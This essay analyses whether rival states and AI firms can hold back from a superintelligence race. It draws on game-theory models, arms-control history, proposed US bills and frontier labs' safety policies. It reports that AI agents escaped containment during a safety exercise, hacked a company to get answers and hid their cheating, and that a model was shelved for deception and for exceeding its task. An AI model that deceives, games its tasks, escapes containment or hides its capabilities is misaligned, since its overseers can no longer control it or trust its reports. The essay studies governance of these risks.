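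Governments could instead forbid the abilities they fear. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate by itself for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains, and could modify itself to get around human control.

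Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AGI would meet the first test, and arguably some current models already do.

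Politicians use the word even more loosely. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence would first have to agree on what it is.

A sharper definition would still need a reliable test. Unlike the weight of plutonium, test results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out an ability, and the system itself can distort them. Hawley's bill covers "scheming behavior", which includes hiding true capabilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. The agents cheated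 to get a better result than they had earned, whereas a developer under a ban would want its system to look less capable than it was.

Some of the worry about superintelligence concerns AI that improves AI, so a ban could target that instead. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "precursor" trait (one that could lead to superintelligence). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, counts six such traits. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions.

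The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, Reason points out, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier developers have now. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Legislators who want to pause advanced AI development anyway may accept a ban on current systems. As an agreement between rival states, however, such a ban has the same drawback as the Baruch Plan. At least one side already has the systems it would prohibit, so that side would have to give something up rather than just hold back.

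Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. In November 2026, a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, he wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later said that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

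The definition is hard to write because AI has taken over AI research gradually. Software that completes lines of code speeds up research a little, and an agent that runs experiments overnight speeds it up more. Casar presumably wants to ban a tenfold speed-up but not a 10 per cent one, and there is no obvious threshold between them.

Even a developer with full access to its own data can struggle to tell when it has crossed such a line. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

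Acting on an expectation is sensible for a company that wants its safeguards ready in time. A treaty that relied on expectations would work badly, because inspectors can't check what a government expects, and a government that wanted to continue could choose to expect less.

Even an arbitrary limit can be usable. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships by tonnage, although no particular tonnage separates a safe fleet from a dangerous one. Vaynman and Volpe explain that these limits were usable because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its guns, armour and engines. Rivals could accept an equally arbitrary limit on AI if each could check whether the other was keeping to it.

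### Restraint in small steps

Suppose the path to superintelligence has ten equal steps, and the whole path has the payoffs of the profitable technology with a danger of 7 (b = 3, m = 2, v = 4, d = 7). Each step then has b = 0.3, m = 0.2, v = 0.4 and d = 0.7. These numbers are again hypothetical. Dividing all four numbers by ten does not change the game, so each step, like the whole path, is an assurance game with a required confidence of 78 per cent.

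In practice, the gain from each step is quick and fairly certain, while the danger is a small chance of a very large loss. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, a danger of 0.7 means a 0.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. The step is an assurance game only if that chance is above 0.5 per cent (b + m). To know which game it is in, a government would have to measure the risk of a single step to within a fifth of a percentage point, which nobody can do. If it estimates the risk at 0.4 per cent, it is in a prisoner's dilemma at every step and will keep going whatever its rival does.

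The danger may also be concentrated in the last few steps. The early steps would then bring most of the benefits of b and m with almost no risk, and both states would want to take them. The states would have to stop later, when each had more capable systems, more money invested and less time to react to a breach.

Small steps also make breaches harder to answer, because abandoning the whole agreement would seem out of proportion to a single faster training run or a slightly better research agent. If the rival takes one step, a state loses 1.1 (v + d) by doing nothing and only 0.4 (d − b) by taking the same step, so it matches the step. Ten such exchanges leave each side at −4, the same as in an open race, although neither decided to start one.

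But gradual steps can also help. A state that holds back at one step when its rival does not loses 0.7 compared with matching it, instead of the 7 it would lose on the whole path. That loss is small enough for the state to risk finding out whether its rival will reciprocate. Argentina and Brazil built trust through a series of small moves, which worked because each could see what the other had done. Gradual progress gives rivals repeated chances to cooperate if they can see and count the steps, but lets each of them drift away from restraint if they can't.

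### How much inspection an assurance game needs

One can work out roughly how well inspectors would have to see. Suppose that a state puts the probability that its rival is holding back at p. Inspectors would catch a violation with probability τ, and they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the state's confidence rises to

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − τ)).

The table applies this to three of the earlier examples. It shows how often inspectors would have to catch a violation for a clean report to raise a state's confidence to the level it requires.

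| Case | Required confidence | Detection needed if p = 50% | Detection needed if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly bomb | 67% | 50% | 79% |
| Profitable technology, d = 7 | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Limit on superintelligence alone | 91% | 90% | 96% |

A state that distrusts its rival needs much better inspectors than one that is unsure whether to trust it. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which would help because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

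Coe and Vaynman put deterrence at the centre of their model. State B would arm if there were no agreement, and state A can respond by arming too or by going to war. Under a deal, A offers B better terms on whatever they are disputing, and B agrees not to arm. If A catches B cheating, the better terms end. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps its word if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))u ≥ λg − k.

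The right side is B's temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in each round with probability λ, and success leaves B better off by g than being punished would. The left side is what B risks by cheating. The deal can give B at most u more than the punishment outcome. B loses this if its effort succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if A detects the effort first, which happens with probability τ.

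With hypothetical values of u = 10, g = 40 and k = 1, A has to detect a secret effort 22 per cent of the time if the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, A has to detect the effort 63 per cent of the time. A technology that a state can develop quickly in secret therefore needs much closer monitoring, and frontier AI could be such a technology for a state that already has the chips and staff.

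This deal doesn't require an assurance game, because B would like to arm. Inspection can therefore help in a prisoner's dilemma too, but only if it is combined with something valuable that A can withdraw. In an assurance game, a clean inspection report may be enough on its own.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring. This holds even if B could gain a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, A would be no worse off if B cheated than if they had never made a deal, and in the meantime both would save the cost of an arms race.

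Inspectors learn more than whether B is complying. Someone who checks a base for forbidden missiles, for example, also sees how to attack it. A deal must therefore show A, the inspecting side, enough that B would not gain by cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If the least monitoring A would accept is more than B could safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

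The conflict between proving compliance and staying secure contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, so it was largely doing what the United States wanted. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, in Coe and Vaynman's account, it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies found little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but they assumed Iraq was hiding them because it had hidden such work before.

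How much a state has to fear from inspectors depends on what else the inspectors would see. In Coe and Vaynman's comparison, inspections are more dangerous for a country where the government controls the news and the military runs the relevant sites than for one with a free press, where civilian firms run them. The Chinese government might therefore lose more secrecy under an AI agreement than the American government would, although American firms would also have a lot to hide from their competitors.

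### Technologies that arms control can handle

Vaynman and Volpe trace the problem to two properties of a technology. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found that the record broadly fits this pattern.

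| | Confined to a niche | Embedded in many activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles, as with long-range ballistic missiles since the 1970s | Agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Agreements that allow intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and satellites |

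The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to see which it is doing. States could let them in because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no wider security concern. They also thought inspectors could help by confirming to Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

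Vaynman and Volpe call the lower right the "dead zone", and the history of anti-satellite weapons shows why. When the Soviet Union proposed limits on these weapons in the early 1980s, the Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify a ban, because systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but they would have exposed military and civilian secrets. The same two governments agreed to detailed inspections of missiles in 1987 and 1991, so hostility alone doesn't explain the failure.

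In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone. They repeat this assessment in the 2025 collection from Kreps and colleagues and add that AI makes other technologies harder to classify. New software could turn a network of farm drones into a reconnaissance force, perhaps within hours. An autonomous warship needs no crew quarters, so it could look like a cargo ship.

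They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". To check what a general-purpose model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. That would reveal both military plans and the commercial secrets of some of the country's most valuable firms. Suppose the inspections a state would tolerate caught only 30 per cent of violations. A rival that began 50 per cent confident that the state was complying would be 59 per cent confident after an inspection that found no violation, still below the level required in every row of the earlier table. Mutual restraint might still be both sides' first choice, but neither could become confident enough in the other's compliance to act on it.

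*Dual Use Deception* suggests regulating behaviour instead, since the effects of an action are easier to observe than the ability to take it. States could, for example, agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. But they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a late response would be of little use against a system that nobody can shut down.

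Governments can also make a technology's military uses easier to distinguish. Long-range military rockets and space launchers looked much alike until the superpowers put their missiles in underground silos, while civilian space agencies kept their rockets above ground. The silos were meant to help the missiles survive an attack, but also made them easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could separate military from civilian AI in a similar way, by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols, which their proposed cartel would enforce. But rockets already had few uses, whereas AI would still be embedded in many activities, so inspectors would still see other secrets.

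### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to control because it would differ from most civilian AI and, until it succeeded, no economy would depend on it. That would put it in the most favourable corner of the table. They expect such a project to need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. A state could also limit what inspectors learn about its military AI by running it in separate data centres.

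The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, which could be almost anywhere, while Katzke and Futerman want to prevent one kind of project that would need enormous resources.

Katzke and Futerman's argument was stronger when they made it in 2024. A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor model. The leading developers now sell models that also speed up their own research, so progress towards superintelligence comes from developing ordinary products and uses the same staff, chips and code. A dedicated government project would be much easier to notice than a company that kept improving its best model. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less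 compute.

They also argue that inspections could be far from perfect. A state never needs to be certain that its rival will hold back, and they say the confidence it needs falls as the gap widens between mutual restraint and a race, which they think would be disastrous. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, a state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from building alone, 1 from a race and 0 from restraining alone. It then needs only 11 per cent confidence in its rival's restraint, so a state that was undecided about its rival could hold back without any inspectors.

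That figure depends heavily on the payoff to a state that restrains alone. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states see being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If restraining alone is worth −20 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 72 per cent, even though the gap between mutual restraint and a race stays the same. An undecided state would then need inspectors who catch about 62 per cent of violations.

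Several weak methods might together reach that level. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellite images and other intelligence with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into AI chips. If four methods each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 76 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a government that controlled its press, auditors and data centres could make several methods fail at once.

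Controls on chips are the most direct attempt to escape the conflict between transparency and security. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the records account for the snapshots. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, so that nobody could train a large model on unmonitored ones. Ben Harack and co-authors consider a wider range of possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and are more hopeful about verification than Vaynman and Volpe.

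If such methods work, an inspector could confirm how much computing a state had used without learning how its models work, so states could safely allow more monitoring. The methods would be much better at enforcing a compute limit than a ban on particular abilities or on self-improvement. A compute limit is therefore the easiest limit to verify, but it is also the one that better algorithms weaken fastest.

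Even perfect verification would leave both sides with a form of latency. A state that honoured a pause would keep its chips, researchers and existing models, and could resume work within days. Its rival would therefore need inspectors who could detect a resumption quickly as well as reliably. A state with this latency could also threaten to resume work to win concessions, as Volpe found with nuclear technology.

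Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. Governments may be most willing to try arms control when politics is unsettled. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. But verification systems take time to build, so rivals that wait for a political opening before developing them might not have them ready when it comes.

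## When firms do the building

A government that agrees to hold back also has to make its companies comply. This was rarely a problem with nuclear weapons, because states paid for and owned the bombs, and companies worked as contractors. DuPont built and ran the American plutonium plant at Hanford during the Second World War for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It would have lost almost nothing if the government had cancelled the project.

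Companies build most frontier AI, with investors' money, and sell it to the public. They collect much of the gain but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A country can therefore be in an assurance game while its companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Counting only part of the danger

The profitable technology from the first section (b = 3, m = 2, v = 4) gives two states an assurance game when the shared danger is 7, because 7 exceeds b + m. If two rival firms have the same gains and losses as the states, but each counts only half the danger, building alone is worth 3 + 2 − 3.5 = 1.5 to a firm, which is more than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint. If both build, each gets −0.5. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both their governments would prefer that nobody built the technology.

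| Share of the danger a firm counts | Danger as the firm sees it | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | Assurance game | 78% |
| 80% | 5.6 | Assurance game | 92% |
| 50% | 3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | none suffices |
| 40% | 2.8 | Deadlock | none suffices |

A firm would underweight the danger partly because it can't lose more than it is worth. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the firm, further damage costs its shareholders nothing. Executives have some reason to care about the worst outcomes, since they would die in a human extinction like everyone else, but fearing for their own lives doesn't necessarily make them weigh the lives of eight billion others. States have a milder version of this problem because they tend to discount harm to foreigners.

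Firms don't collect all of the gains either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created. If a firm kept half of the gains and counted half of the danger, it would be in the same game as its country, because halving all four quantities doesn't change how the outcomes rank.

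But much of what a firm gains by being first comes from other firms in the same country. When one American developer takes customers from another, the United States gains little, while the winner's m and the loser's v may be very large. Competition at home can therefore push firms to race even if most of AI's benefits go to their customers.

### The effect of more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

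A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The price is an extra disaster risk of ε, but the team pays it only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the price balance at

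s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this number is above 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team that will probably lose has little to lose by being careless.

The table applies the formulas to a case with e = 1 and μ = 2. It shows the probability of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

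Adding teams makes disaster more likely in every row. Letting teams know how strong their rivals are also makes it more likely, at least with two teams, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. This is only limited evidence against inspections, since the teams in the model have no agreement to check. Inspectors who verified a pause might reassure each side that the other was complying, but they might also reveal that the race was close.

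More competitors can also make the race safer. Suppose teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5. When capability matters little (μ = 1), going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. When it matters a lot (μ = 6), the same change lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge is usually the most useful step, and also recommend sharing technology to reduce enmity.

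This model can't show when restraint would be stable, because nobody in it can decline to race and the winner takes everything. A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), addresses part of this gap by simulating a race in which developers copy whichever strategies are doing well. If supremacy is close, developers who ignore safety win and society is worse off. If it is far off, taking risks is better for society under some conditions, and strict rules would then do harm.

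Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful about companies. They argue that liability, regulation and customers who want safe products give firms reasons to be careful. Firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from joint caution (R), lose less when a rival cheats (S), gain less by cheating (T) and suffer more if everyone cheats (P).

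### Promises to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented case of a company deciding how far its restraint should depend on its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 applied this commitment to model theft. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (the third tier of its safeguards).

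Anthropic had already qualified that promise in a footnote, reserving the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It also promised that in this case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

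In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around this exception. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stated reason is a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

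Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which concern highly capable models, roughly those that could automate its research or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
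- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.

The first commitment covers a leader that can safely wait because nobody is about to overtake it. The second is close to how a player in an assurance game would behave. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in its April update to the policy it stated more clearly that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). This gives competitors little assurance, because Anthropic is equally free not to pause.

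The word "every" also makes the second commitment hard to trigger. Suppose a developer has five competitors and thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, independently of the others. It can be only 59 per cent sure that all five are careful. To reach the 78 per cent that the profitable technology requires, it would have to be 95 per cent sure of each.

Other laboratories have similar clauses. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year said the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, said the company would stop competing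 with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first.

If every company waits for proof that the others are safe, none has to be the first to show restraint. They could all end up racing even if they all sincerely prefer joint caution.

### Critics of the revision and Anthropic's replies

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The criticism grew over the year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, and that some of them argued it had pushed the whole industry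 closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day its shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising its policy. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results gave it a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. On this last point, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

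An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its old policy, and that the policy's ideas later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person essay on the policy's aims, describes a hope that governments would treat such voluntary practices as a minimum if they ever decided to regulate.

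Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice often told the companies they had turned down why, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

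The reply is fairly convincing about precautions that require little sacrifice, but less so about pauses. By Anthropic's own account, when it changed the policy it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals pressed on. Competitors therefore saw a company withdraw a promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice, and they have good reason to discount the next one. If the executive's remark reflects the company's thinking, Anthropic saw restraining alone (S) as much worse than racing (P), and a company with those payoffs must be very confident in its rivals before it holds back.

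### When companies did hold back

Companies sometimes restrain themselves without waiting for others. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. The decision had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

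A company that cared only about beating its rivals to market would probably have released the model, so OpenAI's decision not to is evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma. But customers would have noticed these faults. They don't want to pay for an agent that lies to them and uses their apps without permission, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm itself. The decision is weaker evidence of how firms would handle dangers that fall mainly on third parties.

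Also, OpenAI had already trained the model, so it gave up a product but kept what it had learned. The delay was short. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic went a step further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better align the model and make it harder to steal. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. Nolan and ABC News describe a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. A company that pauses only releases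 can keep using stronger models to speed up its own research.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking were also circulating. Still, investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a serious loss, though they might react differently to a six-month one.

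In the same announcement, Amodei says he wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. He would accept a wait four to six times as long if it bound everyone, as one would expect from a company whose restraint depends on its competitors'. Even then he rejects a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, he sees much more enmity between countries than between companies.

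### Whether governments can bind their companies

A government can in principle solve the problem among its own firms by penalizing those that build, whereas rival states have no authority above them that can impose such penalties. In the example in which each firm counts half the danger, a penalty of more than 1.5 on building makes holding back a firm's best choice if its rivals also hold back. A penalty of more than 7 makes a firm hold back whatever its rivals do.

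But the government would not want to keep its own firms idle while foreign firms built, because it too does better by matching a rival that builds. Effective domestic regulation therefore returns the decision to states, which in this example are in an assurance game. Each government would then have to believe that the other wanted restraint and could impose it on its firms.

American law gives Washington much less control over AI than it had over the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the owner of bomb material and of the plants that produced it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but a president would struggle to act without one. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense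 Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, to make developers report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Trump administration has since relied on promises. In September 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That would make audits compulsory, but audits don't limit what a company may build.

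Beijing has shown that it can act against companies much faster than Washington can. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the government barred firms that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which no American president could do by decree, and most of a huge industry collapsed within months.

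China has not used this power to slow frontier AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many public services but exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, and a dangerous system would first appear in that research. In 2025 the government launched an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the whole economy. Chinese developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download, and no regulator can recall the downloaded copies.

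The Chinese government could probably stop its developers more easily than the US government could, but foreigners would find it harder to check whether it had, so Washington would have to worry about Beijing's honesty. In the United States, journalists, courts and securities filings would reveal a good deal about whether firms were complying, but Beijing would have to worry that a new president or a court could end the policy.

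Either government might also be unwilling to bind firms it regards as national champions. In 2025 investors and executives in the American AI industry set up Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. If firms persuade a government to adopt their view of the danger, it will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its citizens would be better off with restraint.

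### Few firms and scarce chips

The frontier AI industry is in some ways easier to govern than nuclear weapons were. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, whereas dozens of countries could have built a bomb. These companies are also subject to the laws of the countries they work in, while a state is free to leave the NPT.

The firms also all need the same scarce equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI chips are a good target for regulation because governments can detect them, count them and deny them to particular users. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. The US government already uses this dependence against Chinese developers through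 export controls.

This is a strong argument that the American government could restrain American firms if it chose to. It would need to watch a few dozen large sites, and several of the firms' own leaders are asking for rules. The argument is weaker for restraint between the United States and China. The United States and its partners mostly control the chips, so the Chinese government sees the use of that control to slow China as an attempt to win the race. It also encourages China to build its own supply chain, which would make the chips less useful for enforcement later.

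Governments also depend on the companies to learn what the systems can do. Even an outside evaluator with access to a laboratory's internal data relies on the laboratory's staff to explain what the data mean. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would reduce this dependence, and Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

### Giving firms a reason to join

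Besides avoiding penalties, firms may have commercial reasons to accept restraint. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that this would be true of their proposed cartel for separating military from civilian AI. Governments could pay a premium for systems that meet the cartel's standards, which might include verifiable watermarks. They could also exclude companies that refuse to join from lucrative markets and help members pay for compliance.

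The precedent is the market in nuclear technology. After India's test in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany and three other exporters began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. French and West German companies had been competing for foreign orders by offering sensitive enrichment and reprocessing plants along with reactors. A supplier that refused to sell such plants risked losing the whole order to a competitor that offered them. Common rules let each government restrain its exporters with much less risk of losing business to a rival. Firms also had reason to accept the rules, since they depended on their governments for export licences and finance.

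The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of these meetings, shows that rivals can run a cartel together. The Soviet Union was a founding participant, and China joined in 2004. The group has also been fragile. Besides the lapse in coordination that ended in 1991, it exempted India from its main rule in 2008 at the urging of the United States, which acted partly because it wanted India as a partner.

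Suppose again that firms in the example count half the danger. If a firm that breaks the standards loses market access worth 3.5, its gain from building falls from 3 to −0.5. Building alone is then worth −2, so the firm prefers mutual restraint and will hold back if it is at least 64 per cent confident that its rival will too. Large customers could plausibly impose a loss of that size. A government-backed cartel might also protect firms from antitrust law, under which an agreement among competitors to delay their products could count as illegal collusion.

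The nuclear exporters agreed to restrict what they sold to others, but they could keep their own reactors, and the rules made it harder for newcomers to compete with them. Vaynman and Volpe likewise ask AI firms to label and separate their products, which would leave the firms free to make those products more capable. Leading firms might welcome such rules for the same reason the exporters did. A limit on superintelligence, however, would prevent them from building what they are competing to build, and market access is worth less to a company that expects its next system to transform every market.

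## Whether the risk of catastrophe restores the assurance structure

Most of the evidence so far suggests that restraint is harder with frontier AI than it was with nuclear weapons. The best counterargument is that a bomb mainly threatens the enemy, while a superintelligence might escape human control and destroy its makers too. A government that took this risk seriously enough would not want to build even if it were certain that nobody else would.

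In the notation of the first section, the claim is that the shared danger (d) exceeds the combined gains from building and from being the only builder (b + m). A government that cared only about its own country could accept this.

### Three dangers of a race

Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions and argue that, if they are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

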